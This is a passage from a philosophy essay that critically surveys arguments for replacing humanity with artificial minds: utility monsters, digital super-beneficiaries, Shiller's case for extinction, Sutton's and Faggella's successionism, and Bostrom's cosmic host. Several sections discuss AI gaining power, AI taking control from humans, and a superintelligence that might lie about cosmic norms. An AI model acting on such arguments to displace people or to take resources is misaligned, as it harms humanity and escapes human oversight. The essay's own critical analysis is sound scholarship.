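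Caviola and his colleagues found that beliefs about who is more intelligent or can suffer more explained only a small part of people's choices to favour humans, though many people would say those beliefs are their reason. People were much more willing to help a human being with a severe mental disability than a chimpanzee, even if they believed that the chimpanzee was more intelligent and could suffer more. The result supports Williams's claim that people treat "it's a human being" as a reason by itself, though some may also have been thinking of the disabled person's family.

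The preference for dogs over pigs needs another explanation, since neither is human. Caviola says that people prefer to help dogs even when they know that dogs and pigs are about equally intelligent and equally able to suffer. Perhaps they care more about animals that live with them as companions. If so, the questionnaire may partly measure attachment to familiar companions instead of a ranking of species.

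People who scored higher on the speciesism questionnaire also tended to be more racist, sexist and homophobic, and less empathetic and open-minded in their thinking. Caviola suggests that people who think racism is wrong might therefore question speciesism too. But Bartels and Pizarro refused to make this kind of inference about utilitarianism. If speciesism's correlation with other prejudices counts against it, then the correlation between psychopathy and approval of harming people for the greater good should count against that approval. It would be more consistent to judge both attitudes by the arguments for them.

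Caviola found no correlation between speciesism and age, but Wilks and colleagues, whose work Jaquet cites, found that children prioritise humans over animals less than adults do. This suggests that the strong adult preference is not fully present from the start, and that people may learn part of it from a society that eats some animals and keeps others as pets. But inherited tendencies can also appear late in childhood, so the finding does not prove that people learn the preference. It also does not show which age group is right, since children may be free of an adult prejudice or may not yet understand something about other people that adults understand.

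### When distrust is reasonable

If the partner-choice hypothesis is correct, people would probably dislike someone who kills for the greater good whether or not such killing is ever right. By the same reasoning as in debunking arguments, their dislike is then weak evidence about whether the killer's moral standard is correct. But they may still be right to dislike him, because under this hypothesis relying on such people really was risky.

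The distrust may therefore be a reasonable judgement of the person even if it is a poor guide to whether the act was right. Suppose a woman reports her brother to the police for defrauding pensioners. Her friends might hesitate to tell her their secrets afterwards and still think she did the right thing. Similarly, someone who would never want the impartial judge as a friend could consistently believe that the judge's verdict is correct.

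An impartial person should also accept some reasons for distrust. Someone willing to kill whenever the total comes out right will sometimes get the total wrong. Other people, knowing this, will have to guard against him, and the loss of trust harms everyone. A utilitarian can count these harms, as Sidgwick did when he worried about lies and broken promises. But they do not arise with the judge in the story, who knows everything relevant and has no dealings with the victims. If the killing still seems wrong without the risk of error and the loss of trust, the remaining objection concerns what the judge does to the children, and experiments about partners cannot establish whether that objection is sound.

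The preference for loyal partners may not be unique to humans. Any intelligent creatures that choose their allies and can be betrayed by them might come to distrust those who decide by calculation. Worker bees are born into a hive and don't choose whom to live with, so an intelligent species descended from bees might not find an impartial judge cold. Its members would lack one human source of bias against the judge, but they would also have had less practice at noticing when someone is willing to sacrifice them.

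## Proposals to replace humanity with something of greater value

The impartial judge would give up one city to save ten billion distant creatures, but some arguments imply that all of humanity should be given up. The earliest began as objections to particular moral theories. Karl Popper had proposed that governments should try to reduce suffering rather than increase happiness. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart replied by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone on Earth instantly and painlessly. Smart pointed out that everybody suffers at some time, so a ruler who cared only about reducing suffering would have to use the weapon. He called this ruler a benevolent world-exploder and thought the act would plainly be wicked. Williams's ideal observer, who would annihilate the planet after feeling all its pain, reasons in much the same way.

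Someone who counts happiness as well as suffering can object that the weapon would destroy much happiness. Robert Nozick's utility monster, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), poses a problem for this objection. The monster gets far more well-being from anything it consumes than anyone else would. If a loaf of bread is worth 10 units to a hungry family and 1,000 to the monster, a utilitarian should give the monster the loaf. Utilitarians usually favour sharing because ordinary people enjoy a tenth loaf much less than a first. But the monster's enjoyment doesn't decline in this way, so it should get every loaf, even if the family starves.

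Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, cite Derek Parfit's point that we can hardly imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, but can easily imagine millions of lives. A large enough population could play the same role as a single utility monster.

### A trillion small lives

Suppose that 8 billion people each have 50 units of well-being ahead of them, and that a life of 0 units is no better than no life at all. The resources they will use could instead support a trillion artificial minds with 1 unit each. The people would have 400 billion units in total, and the artificial minds would have 1,000 billion. On the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, replacing the people would be better by 600 billion units.

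Parfit called a conclusion of this kind repugnant, because each of the trillion lives is barely worth living. A person who ranks outcomes by average well-being would keep the humans, who have 50 units each rather than 1. But the average view implies that it is bad to have a child who will enjoy 49 units when everyone else has 50, and it would favour replacement if the artificial minds had 60 units each.

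The verdict also changes if killing people violates a right that no gain in the total can override. In that case, the ruler may not use the weapon, and nobody may starve the family to feed the monster. But this objection is about how the humans disappear. If everybody freely decided not to have children, nobody's right to life would be violated, and a believer in rights might not object to humanity dying out.

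Other people think that only gains and losses to beings who exist, or will exist whatever we do, should count. On their view, the trillion minds lose nothing if nobody ever makes them, so the 1,000 billion units don't count. Killing the humans would cause a loss of 400 billion units and benefit nobody. Even a voluntary end to childbearing would be a mistake if each living person lost 2 units through loneliness and loss of purpose, because the total loss would be 16 billion units with no gain to offset it.

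This defence works only until somebody builds the minds. Once they exist, their losses count too. If there were then resources for only one group, the same view would imply that the humans should give way. Shulman and Bostrom add that a strict version gives people no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of those not yet born, an implication few people would accept.

Finally, the sum might need to reward variety. Suppose each kind of life adds only the square root of its total well-being, so that each addition to the same kind counts for less. With well-being measured in billions of units, a wholly human world then scores 20 and a wholly artificial one about 31.6. The best world scores about 37.4 and gives humans two sevenths of the resources, enough for roughly 2.3 billion of the 8 billion people. If the artificial minds came in ten equally efficient kinds, the best share for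 humans would fall to about 4 per cent, enough for some 300 million people.

### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Derek Shiller thinks artificial creatures could have better lives than we do (*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, 2017). His argument therefore does not rely on enormous numbers of poor lives, and it would still hold if we judged outcomes by average rather than total well-being.

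He assumes that people will be able to build minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including the ability to fall in love, write novels and enjoy mathematics. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human faults such as cruelty, insatiable desires and bodies that decay. Natural selection left us with these faults because they helped our ancestors survive, or at least did not stop them, regardless of whether they made us happy.

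Shiller's argument starts from a common belief about climate policy. Suppose a government burns coal for a small profit and leaves the next century much poorer. The policy also affects who meets whom, so after a few generations the people born are not the ones who would otherwise have existed. A woman born into the hotter world cannot say the policy made her worse off, because without it she would never have lived. Most people still think the policy is wrong. Shiller infers that we should care how well off future beings are, whoever they turn out to be. If it is wrong to make the future much worse for a small gain, he sees no sound reason to deny that we should make a small sacrifice to make it much better.

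Shiller concludes that once artificial lives are significantly better than human ones and use resources more efficiently, humanity should arrange its own extinction. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether this would be a duty, saying only that it would be the "good and decent thing" to do. He finds it about as plausible that we should also replace all other animals, because so many of them suffer in the wild.

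Shiller's argument from coal to extinction is less secure than he suggests. A couple may believe that they must not harm their future children, whoever those turn out to be, and still see no reason to raise a stranger's embryo instead, even if it would probably have a happier life. Shiller would disagree, since he accepts something like Savulescu's principle that parents should choose the child with the best expected life. But a person can object to burning coal without accepting that principle, because the climate case doesn't ask parents to give up having descendants of their own.

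The last humans may also lose more than he allows. Much of what people do now, such as cancer research or planting oaks, makes more sense if others will carry on afterwards. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that artificial beings could provide what he calls a collective afterlife, in which humanlike lives continue after we die. If Danaher is right, the last humans need not despair. But his argument supports creating artificial offspring, which people could do while still having ordinary children.

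Shiller answers several other objections. Some people say that struggle and failure give human life its depth. He replies that it would be very lucky if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery, and that designers could give artificial creatures any weaknesses that were good for them. Others would rather improve human beings. He thinks it would be easier to start from scratch than to repair a body that wasn't designed to be easy to repair, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and land. Others value humanity for the diversity it adds. He replies that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

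This reply answers the objection as stated, but it may not satisfy the people who make it. Someone who loves human life usually loves particular people, cities and languages, and would not feel that a small settlement had saved them. Shiller regards such attachments as understandable and compares them with biases in favour of one's own race or sex. The comparison seems unfair for many of these attachments, since a father who refuses to exchange his daughter for a happier girl isn't underrating the other girl.

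Shiller admits that a sceptic could treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. The sceptic could deny that we can make artificial minds or ever know that we have, deny that we owe much to future generations, or hold that something in human beings is irreplaceable. Shiller finds doubts about artificial minds very reasonable, but warns that anyone who strongly dislikes the conclusion should not rely on them alone, because a better understanding of minds might remove them.

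### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they suggest nine ways digital minds might become one. They avoid the word "monster", which they think could be insulting to the beings it describes.

Some of these proposals depend only on how much life a given amount of resources can support. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A mind on fast hardware might also experience thousands of years in one calendar year.

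Designers could perhaps also build minds whose joys are as strong as the worst human agony. Natural selection favored more intense pain than pleasure because a few seconds in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, whereas no single meal matters nearly as much. Designers would not have to copy this imbalance. On theories that equate well-being with getting what one wants, high well-being might be even easier to achieve. A mind that wanted only for there to be at least fourteen stars would be satisfied at once, though many readers will see this example as an objection to the theory rather than a reason to build the mind.

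*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that the original paper conflates a single being that gains more than a human from the same resources with many beings that together outweigh a human. This objection is fair, because people who think it absurd to feed one greedy creature at everyone else's expense often agree that ten people's hunger matters more than one person's. The case of many beings is therefore harder to dismiss than Nozick's utility monster, even though the humans might end up equally hungry in both.

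Rejecting utilitarianism would not remove the problem either. Suppose a world government pays each of 8 billion people a basic income of $10,000 a year, which costs $80 trillion. Digital minds then copy themselves until there are 792 billion of them, each with an equal claim to the income. The same fund now pays everyone $100 a year. A digital mind may be able to live on that, but humans would starve. This result follows from equal treatment, without adding up anyone's well-being. If the digital minds also had one vote each, they would outvote humans by 99 to 1.

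To prevent this, a society would have to favour humans or limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy. They find limits on copying easier to defend, because we would probably also restrict human reproduction if people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste. Agar's species-relativism gives humans a reason to stay human. According to Shulman and Bostrom, he also thinks the claims that such beings would have on us are a reason not to create them.

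Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans got 0.01 per cent, utilitarians would have nearly everything they wanted. Humans might also have 90 per cent or more of what they wanted, because advanced technology could make their share far larger than all the world's wealth today.

This seems an excellent bargain to make in advance, but a strict utilitarian would still have a reason to take the last 0.01 per cent afterwards. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to keep the agreement, but they worry about whether it is acceptable to engineer someone's consent. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad, 2024) describes a more general version of the problem, arguing that it would be extremely hard to avoid both building AI that threatens humanity and mistreating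 AI that deserves moral consideration.

### Succession as something to welcome

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, thinks that humans will inevitably lose their dominant position to AI or technologically augmented humans, whatever philosophers decide. He gave four reasons in Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*: no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

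Sutton also encouraged people to feel good about it. He said that this is one of four great stages from "the point of view of the universe": dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing things that it designs and understands. Sidgwick used the same phrase for a sum of everyone's good. Sutton's stages are instead ordered by novelty or complexity, since turning dust into stars makes nothing happier. Someone who admires complexity still needs a reason to think that more of it is better for anybody.

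Sutton said that people can choose whether to regard these machines as their offspring. Patel replied that kinship is not much comfort, because the Nazis were human and we would not want to hand the future to them. He compared Sutton's openness to change to that of a Russian who was tired of the tsar and had not asked what the Bolsheviks intended. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, and added that any change should be voluntary. That condition fits badly with his argument, because if nobody is in charge and power goes to whatever is most intelligent, it is unclear who would ask humans for their consent or respect a refusal.

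Daniel Faggella, who runs a podcast about what should come after humanity, is more selective about successors. Sigal Samuel's *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'* describes Faggella's "worthy successor" as an AI so advanced that humanity would willingly give it control. Faggella wants it to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and kinds of experience. In January 2026, he and the journalist Robert Wright (2026) discussed whether it matters if AI is sentient and which forms of succession people should try to avoid.

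The cosmologist Brian Thomas Swimme, a guest in Faggella's *Brian Thomas Swimme*, starts from the claim that humanity is not the centre of value. Many people who would hate to be replaced could agree. For example, a person who thinks that whales matter for their own sake rejects the idea that only humans count, but does not conclude that whales should replace humans.

### Would anybody be there?

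Faggella's *Martin Rees*, an interview with the British cosmologist, is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". The subtitle combines a question of fact with a claim about value, and people who reject its conclusion may disagree about either one.

In the earlier example, a trillion artificial lives were worth 1,000 billion units if they were worth anything. On any theory that counts only experience, they are worth nothing if the minds feel nothing. If the probability that they are conscious is p, their expected value is 1,000 billion times p, which exceeds the humans' 400 billion only if p is more than 0.4. Two people who put p at 0.1 and 0.9 will therefore give opposite advice even if they use the same moral standard. They could in principle settle their disagreement by learning more about minds, but nobody has yet found a test of consciousness that everyone accepts.

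Suppose both become certain that the minds are conscious and happy. Humans should then step aside, according to Rees's sentence. A believer in rights may still refuse to let anyone push humans aside, and a father may still care more about his daughter than about a trillion happy strangers. More information about the machines would not change either one's mind, because they disagree with the total view about what to do given the facts.

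The two kinds of disagreement are easy to confuse. People who say "a machine could never really feel anything" sometimes still oppose replacement when asked to suppose that one could, which means consciousness was not their main objection.

### Plastic forests

Successionism is a term critics often use for the belief that AI should replace humanity or take over its decisions. *Alignment and succession*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, credits the word to Andrew Critch and distinguishes two forms of the belief. The first is that humans should not steer the future, and the second is that a universe without humans or other organic life, in which only AIs have experiences, could be as good as ours or better. Someone could hold the first without the second, since a wise machine might govern a world full of contented people.

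In the essay, someone walking in a forest meets a "forest successionist", who asks what she likes about real plants. She mentions the smell, the insects and the sound of leaves in the wind. He offers to build plastic plants that have more of each, and when she declines, he accuses her of depriving future generations. The essay argues that she can't list everything that makes the forest good, so a machine that maximised the items on her list might destroy the rest. It makes the same objection to defining value as complexity or entropy, because maximising complexity would produce random noise and maximising entropy would produce a thin cloud of gas.

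A reader replied that plastic plants are an unfairly bad proposal. Loggers have already cut many American forests several times, and a fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut, so the forest she is defending is already a poor replacement. The reader would gladly accept a new one with trees the size of redwoods, peaches, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes. So someone can love forests without opposing every replacement. But the reader chose the new forest based on what people already enjoy about forests, which is what the essay wanted the stranger to do.

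One critic describes successionism as a moral argument for letting humanity end. On this view, a developer who believes humanity's successor will be better has less reason to prevent a disaster, and can even feel noble about causing one. The charge is unfair to Shiller, who rules out force, and to Faggella, who thinks some successors would be unworthy. It is more serious for anyone who thinks greater intelligence is enough to make a successor good.

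The essay's remedy is a kind of territoriality, in which people may protect their share of the universe and pursue their own goals without proving that these are objectively best. The reader who imagined the better forest also asked why the founders of AI companies, or the AIs themselves, could not claim the same right. If they could, territoriality would favour whoever was strongest. The essay needs a further principle that binds AIs as well as humans, such as that everyone should leave others some room.

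### Nine digits out of ten

In 2009 Yudkowsky gave a more general reason to expect replacement to go badly. He argued that human value has many parts and that losing even one could ruin the future. He compared this to dialling a friend's phone number with one of the ten digits wrong, which doesn't reach somebody who is 90 per cent like the friend. A mind that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever across the galaxy. Another that preserved everything except consciousness might fill the galaxy with brilliant activity that nobody experiences.

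Whether value is this fragile depends on how its parts combine. Suppose value has ten parts, and a successor gets each of them 90 per cent right. If the parts add, the future is 90 per cent as good as it could have been. If they multiply, it is only about 35 per cent as good, and a successor that misses one part altogether produces nothing of value. Consciousness looks like a part that multiplies, because without it there is nobody to enjoy the others. Humour looks more like one that adds, because a galaxy of kind, curious and affectionate people who never joked would lack something of value but still have much of it.

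*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* objects that people undervalue futures shaped by such AIs because they imagine a paperclip maximiser, a machine that would turn everything it could reach into paperclips. The author bases this suspicion partly on a Twitter poll, which is weak evidence. The objection still has some force, because developers train current AI systems on human writing and then reward them for behaving well, so the systems' values need not resemble a random choice from all possible values. But a machine can learn to describe kindness without caring about it, just as a human villain can.

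Yudkowsky's critics also call him parochial for wanting the future to inherit human values. He replies that he wants a cosmopolitan future, full of minds very different from ours whose lives would surprise us, and that this wish is a human value. A paperclip maximiser would take no pleasure in meeting strange minds. So people who hope AI will fill the galaxy with wonderful alien civilisations are hoping it will share one of their own less common values.

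This point usefully distinguishes being open-minded from letting go of human values. A man who loves unfamiliar music can still tell it from a car alarm, and he would have no reason to prefer the music if he welcomed every sound equally. But the fact that humans hold the cosmopolitan value does not settle whether other minds could hold it too. Sidgwick would expect any mind that reasoned well to welcome happiness wherever it occurred. If he was right, a good future might depend less on us than Yudkowsky thinks.

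### Otherness and control

Joe Carlsmith, an American philosopher, shares many of Yudkowsky's fears about AI, but in a series of essays published in 2024 he worried about their implications. If a small difference in values can ruin the future once a powerful mind acts on it, then small differences between people's values should be able to do the same. Your neighbour might care a little more about tradition than you do and a little less about animals. Given unlimited power, each of you might create a world that the other thought almost worthless. The argument for preventing machines from controlling the future could then also justify preventing your neighbour from controlling it, and everyone would have a reason to seize control first.

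One answer is that humans would agree far more closely after careful reflection. Carlsmith doubts we can count on this. He puts more weight on the human values that help us live with people whose values differ from ours, such as tolerance, fair shares and respect for boundaries. People who hold these values don't judge every outcome by how closely it matches their own ideal. They can think a neighbour's garden ugly and still believe it would be wrong to dig it up. Carlsmith would extend some of this decency to AIs, including those with strange aims.

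He distinguishes gentleness from trust. One of the essays discusses Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears, spent thirteen summers among them in Alaska, and was killed by one. Treadwell was right that the bears were worth caring about, but he badly misjudged how they would behave.

Carlsmith's view helps explain why the compromise between humans and super-beneficiaries seems attractive even to people who would get more by refusing it. It is less helpful when a successor respects no boundaries, because tolerance is a way for several parties to share a world, and a machine that takes everything leaves no other parties.

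### When to hand over the keys

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, asked which AIs would be good successors to humanity even if they did not share human aims. He calls an AI a good successor if handing the world to it now would be better than taking a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI, one that tries to do what people want. If extinction is worth 0 and getting an aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so the future under the successor would have to be worth more than 0.9.

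Christiano thought people were too quick to compare AIs with children. We raise children to be different from us and are usually glad when they succeed. But we also create companies, and nobody would feel much pride if an automated soft-drinks firm spread across the stars, maximising something like profit. He also warned that people might confuse caring about an AI's welfare with endorsing its aims. We can have a duty not to make a machine suffer and still have no reason to want it to run the universe, just as we may owe a prisoner decent treatment without wanting him to be president. This confusion is more likely because companies can design machines to evoke sympathy.

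Still, he thought an unaligned AI might also be a good successor. In one example, people simulate the evolution of a civilisation on a computer and then give it control of the real world. If that civilisation arose in much the same way as ours, it might be about as good as ours. He added that civilisations might all do better if each were willing to hand over to a decent simulated one instead of risking extinction. To stop ruthless civilisations from taking advantage, each would test whether the creatures it had simulated would make the same offer to somebody else. This would work only if we could predict what the simulated creatures would do with great power by watching them before they had it, which is very hard even with human politicians.

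Christiano tentatively guessed that AIs with other aims might recover about 25 per cent of the value lost by failing to build an aligned one, though he thought further reflection could lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90 per cent. Given this uncertainty, he preferred to build aligned AI and keep the choice open, because people could not reverse a decision to hand over the future once they were gone.

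Shiller could accept this advice too. If a better species would flourish for a million years, waiting a century before making way for it would lose one ten-thousandth of that future. The delay would be worth it if a hundred years of study reduced the chance of choosing a worthless successor by more than one in ten thousand, which seems a very modest hope. The calculation assumes that the delay is safe and that humans would still be willing to hand over afterwards, though after another century in charge they might find a reason to reject every candidate.

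## Bostrom's cosmic host

Shiller and Christiano both leave it to humans to decide when a successor is good enough to take over, but Bostrom thinks others may be entitled to a say. His 2024 draft, "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host", defines the cosmic host as the being or beings "whose preferences and concordats dominate at the largest scale". They might be civilisations that span galaxies, people who run a simulation that contains us, gods, or superintelligences (artificial minds far more capable than any human). He argues that if they share norms, humans have reason to respect those norms and to build superintelligence that respects them too. He offers this as one consideration among many in deciding what to do about AI.

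### Several possible hosts

Bostrom thinks there probably is a host, because one could exist in any of several ways:

- Our world may be a simulation. If advanced civilisations run vast numbers of simulations of people like us, most people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and somebody runs them.
- The universe may be infinite. If it is also much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations, though most of them could never reach us.
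- There may be many universes, as some theories in physics imply.
- There may be a god or gods.
- Human beings may create superintelligences that come to dominate this part of the universe.

Physics could also affect how likely it is that we live in a simulation. Suppose a quantum event with two equally likely outcomes decides whether a civilisation ever runs simulations, and that if it does, it simulates 1,000 people for every real one. If only one outcome happens, you have about a 50 per cent chance of living in a simulation, provided you don't treat your own existence as evidence that there are many people. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, both outcomes happen, in different branches of reality. The two branches together contain 1,000 simulated people for every two real ones, so your chance of being simulated rises to 99.8 per cent.

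Having several routes to a host makes it more likely that some host exists, but not that any particular one does. If each of the five possible hosts had an independent 20 per cent chance of existing, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, but they might want opposite things. A simulator might also have complete power over our world and almost none in its own, as a student with a spare computer would. A host that humans had yet to create could hardly tell them what to build, since its norms would depend on what they built.

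### Agreement without contact

Sending a message to the Andromeda galaxy and getting a reply would take about five million years, and many members of the host could never exchange messages. Bostrom suggests they might still come to share norms because they develop in similar ways. Societies that take advice from AI and can redesign themselves might settle into the same few stable arrangements. Members that do meet could develop norms as countries do, and even two countries at war may both wish someone could force them to stop.

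Members could also coordinate by predicting one another. Suppose civilisations A and B will never meet, and each can spend 1 unit of its resources on something the other values at 3 units. If they reason alike, A's decision is evidence about B's. If A's decision to help raises the probability that B helps by p, A expects to gain 3p and lose 1, so it should help whenever p is greater than one third. This is called evidential cooperation in large worlds. It resembles reciprocal altruism, except that B will never know whether A helped.

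Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because A's choice cannot cause anything to happen where B lives. Whatever B does, A is 1 unit better off if it keeps its resources. The reasoning also depends on the two civilisations thinking alike. If B's mind is very different from A's, p may be close to zero.

### Reasons of prudence

The host might be able to help or harm us. A simulator could end our world, a god could judge us after death, and an advanced civilisation could arrive. Bostrom (2022), in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, adds that the host could matter even if it never acted on us directly. He imagines a worker who deals only with a junior manager but still benefits from knowing what the senior manager wants, because that affects how the junior manager will react.

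These are ordinary reasons of self-interest, and they don't imply that the host's wishes are good. Acting on them also requires some idea of what the host rewards. A simulator might be running our world to see which creatures obey, or to see which think for themselves.

### Norms that make morality

One of the moral grounds is that cosmic norms, or some idealised version of them, might be part of what makes moral claims true. This idea draws on *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, in which Bostrom takes a society's moral norms to be the rules that would describe its members' praise and blame if they were slightly better informed and more consistent. On this view, if villagers condemn a woman for poisoning a well that nobody has poisoned, she has broken no moral norm, because they would stop blaming her once they learned the facts.

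The idealisation is only slight because people use their understanding of the norms to predict how others will react. Bostrom writes that if your accusers would forgive you only after reflecting for a million years, you will still get a "bucket of filth" poured over your head.

Communities can contain smaller communities with their own norms. A surgeon, for example, belongs to a hospital, a profession and a country. The cosmic host might form the largest community, and Bostrom calls its norms "higher morality". These norms could be far more idealised than human ones, because the host's members would have had the intelligence and the time to work out what they would think after long reflection. On this theory, the host's attitudes rather than human ones determine what is right, much as attitudes determine the price of a diamond.

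His reason for keeping the idealisation slight makes it harder to include the host. Villagers can't expect blame from beings elsewhere in the galaxy who have never heard of their village. He answers that people can appeal from a local rule to a higher one, as a defendant can argue that a town's by-law conflicts with national law. But he admits that such an appeal will probably fail if it requires people to reflect much further than they normally would.

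The theory also gives powerful people more influence over what is right, because they have more say in which norms develop. Bostrom replies that norms protecting the weak can develop too, for instance when one part of an elite needs popular support against another. He adds that "wrong" may work like "water" in Putnam's Twin Earth story. People whose norm was "might makes right" could then truly call oppression "right" in their own language without making it right in ours. This is a good reply, but if human usage fixes what "right" refers to, the host's norms determine what is right only if that usage already defers to them, which is doubtful.

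### What a guest owes

We might instead owe the host deference even if its norms are not part of morality. Besides the travellers who want the train window open, Bostrom mentions a guest who follows the odd rules of someone else's house, and a new immigrant who obeys a mildly harmful law even when nobody would catch him breaking it. Many moral theories can accept these examples.

But the guest accepted an invitation and can go home, and the immigrant chose the country and uses its roads and courts. Humans did not come to the cosmos from somewhere else, so they are more like islanders whom a distant king has claimed as subjects without telling them. If the king loves the island's seabirds, the islanders have some reason not to kill them for fun, but much less reason to give him their only harbour. All three examples involve small sacrifices, so they support courtesy towards the host but not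 large sacrifices.

### Whether the host knows better

If moral truth does not depend on what anyone wants, the host may be better than we are at finding it. Its members know far more than we do about almost everything else, and Bostrom doubts that our species is a better judge of morality than they are.

The size of the host helps only if its members are more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose that 101 members vote on a moral question, that they make their mistakes independently, and that each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority then has about a 98 per cent chance of being right. If each member has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority's chance falls to about 2 per cent. Street's argument gives a reason to doubt that the members are reliable, because natural selection on other planets would also have favoured useful values over true ones. If similar pressures shaped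 them all, their mistakes would not be independent either, and the majority of a million members might be little more reliable than a single member.

Superintelligences might escape the influence of their makers' history, but learning more facts would not necessarily correct the values they started with. A Pebblesorter could learn all of physics and still care only about heaps of pebbles. If the host called something good that no human could recognise as good, Mill's objection to Mansel would also apply to the host.

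The claim that the host is a good judge of morality also conflicts with the claim that its norms make acts right, because a good judge can be wrong about which acts are right, while a host whose norms make them right cannot. Bostrom offers these grounds as alternatives, so the conflict is no objection to him, but readers cannot combine them into a stronger case. His practical advice, which is sensible whether or not there is a host, is to imagine how a dispute would look to beings with a different evolutionary origin and to keep options open until we know more.

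### A good cosmic citizen

Bostrom thinks we should want any superintelligence we build to be a good cosmic citizen, much as parents usually want their children to become good citizens as well as happy adults. A good cosmic citizen keeps to the host's norms as its power grows. It cooperates with other members and contributes to the common good, but it may spend some of its resources on its own purposes. It may also have some say in the norms, although it cannot decide for itself how much. If members of the host are fighting, it might help make peace, as neutral countries sometimes do.

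Beings whose desires are easier to satisfy tend to make better neighbours. Most people would prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, because one galaxy would already provide nearly everything they want. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would be indifferent, since both options give one galaxy on average, and it would have more reason than people to fight for the other ninety-nine. Bostrom infers that the host might want us to succeed in giving AI human-like aims. But he also considers a host made up mostly of AIs whose makers failed at this and which all ended up with the same goal. Such a host might prefer us to fail too.

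Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could learn cosmic norms that humans cannot, because it would be better at working out what other advanced minds want and why one should cooperate with them. It would also have the power to act on what it learned. In the extreme case, it would shut itself down if it concluded that the cosmic host would rather it did not exist. Bostrom therefore suspects the host would want us to build superintelligence and would dislike delays that made us less likely ever to build it. He worries more about a worldwide six-month ban than about a leading company pausing for six months to check its safety measures, because opposition to AI might harden during the ban and make it permanent.

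Superior intelligence would help with questions that reasoning can answer, such as which strategies do well among minds that predict one another, but it cannot replace evidence about which minds exist. As Bostrom recognises, the superintelligence would also have to care about the host's norms, unless obeying them served its own interests. If it announced that the host wanted humans to give up the oceans, people would have no way to tell whether this was a discovery, a mistake or a lie.

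### God under another name

Lincoln Cannon is a religious transhumanist, someone who hopes technology will take humanity far beyond its present limits. In *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, Cannon (2024) rewrites Bostrom's conclusions with "God" in place of "cosmic host". In his view, whatever functions as God is God. He compares cosmic norms to divine law, and the host's limited control over some regions to the Mormon teaching that God leads by influence rather than force. Bostrom allows that the host may have supernatural members, but Cannon thinks God is part of nature and finds the alternative incoherent.

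Cannon also expects superintelligences of roughly equal power to cooperate, and argues that enough cooperation would be practically indistinguishable from compassion. This may be true of how they treat one another, but two empires can keep the peace between themselves while both exploit a small country, and humans would be in the small country's position. If God is defined by function, Stapledon's Star Maker would also count as God, although he delights in his creatures' pain. Most believers want to say that God is good, and Cannon needs more than the host's power or its treatment of equals to show that the host is good.

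### Five assumptions

*What can we say about the cosmic host* divides the argument into five assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before it:

- Rationality: some account of rational choice applies to aliens and superintelligences.
- Coordination: at least some of them can coordinate on a very large scale.
- Preferences: they have stable preferences about what happens in the cosmos at large.
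- Normativity: some of these preferences give us moral or prudential reasons.
- Discoverability: superintelligence could find out what the preferences are.

If each of the five assumptions had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them were true would be about 17 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show how an argument can seem plausible at every step and still probably fail.

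The author doubts the assumption of rationality because animals can behave intelligently in their surroundings without becoming anything like us. Octopuses, for example, use their arms in clever ways but have no advanced technology. An alien species might likewise be well adapted to its world and have nothing we would call a norm. This is a good reason for caution about aliens in general, but it is a weaker objection to the cosmic host. Beings that run simulations or settle galaxies must be able to pursue plans for a very long time, and it is hard to see how they could do so without being rational in some sense.

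The assumption about preferences seems less secure. An advanced civilisation might hide because it feared its neighbours, or switch itself off for billions of years until the universe was colder and computing took less energy. It might also think it wrong to interfere with others. Bostrom could exclude such civilisations from the host because they don't try to influence much, but the host might then be an interfering minority, whose opinions would be poor evidence of what advanced minds in general believe.

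### Norms and domination

The analysis also distinguishes a norm from domination. People who share a norm expect one another to follow it, and they sustain it by restraining themselves and holding others to it. If a rule lasts only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort, there is no norm between the strong and the weak. The same is true between us and a simulator who can delete us at will and whom we can neither help nor hurt.

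The host's members might still have norms among themselves about how to treat us. Many countries require slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them. This is a norm among humans, who can blame and punish one another for breaking it, and it protects cows without giving them any duties. Similarly, a cosmic rule against tormenting weaker civilisations would be very good for humanity, but it would not by itself oblige humans to obey the beings who kept it.

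Bostrom says we should not insist on the voting scheme that seems fairest to us if the cosmic order uses another. This is reasonable advice for a citizen who loses a vote under rules she dislikes, because she took part and may win next time. It is much less convincing for someone who never had a vote, and Williams's resisters would regard it as advice to collaborate. We would have more reason to obey a rule if the host's powerful members also obeyed it when it was against their interests, and if we could argue against it and sometimes win.

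### Following norms that nobody knows

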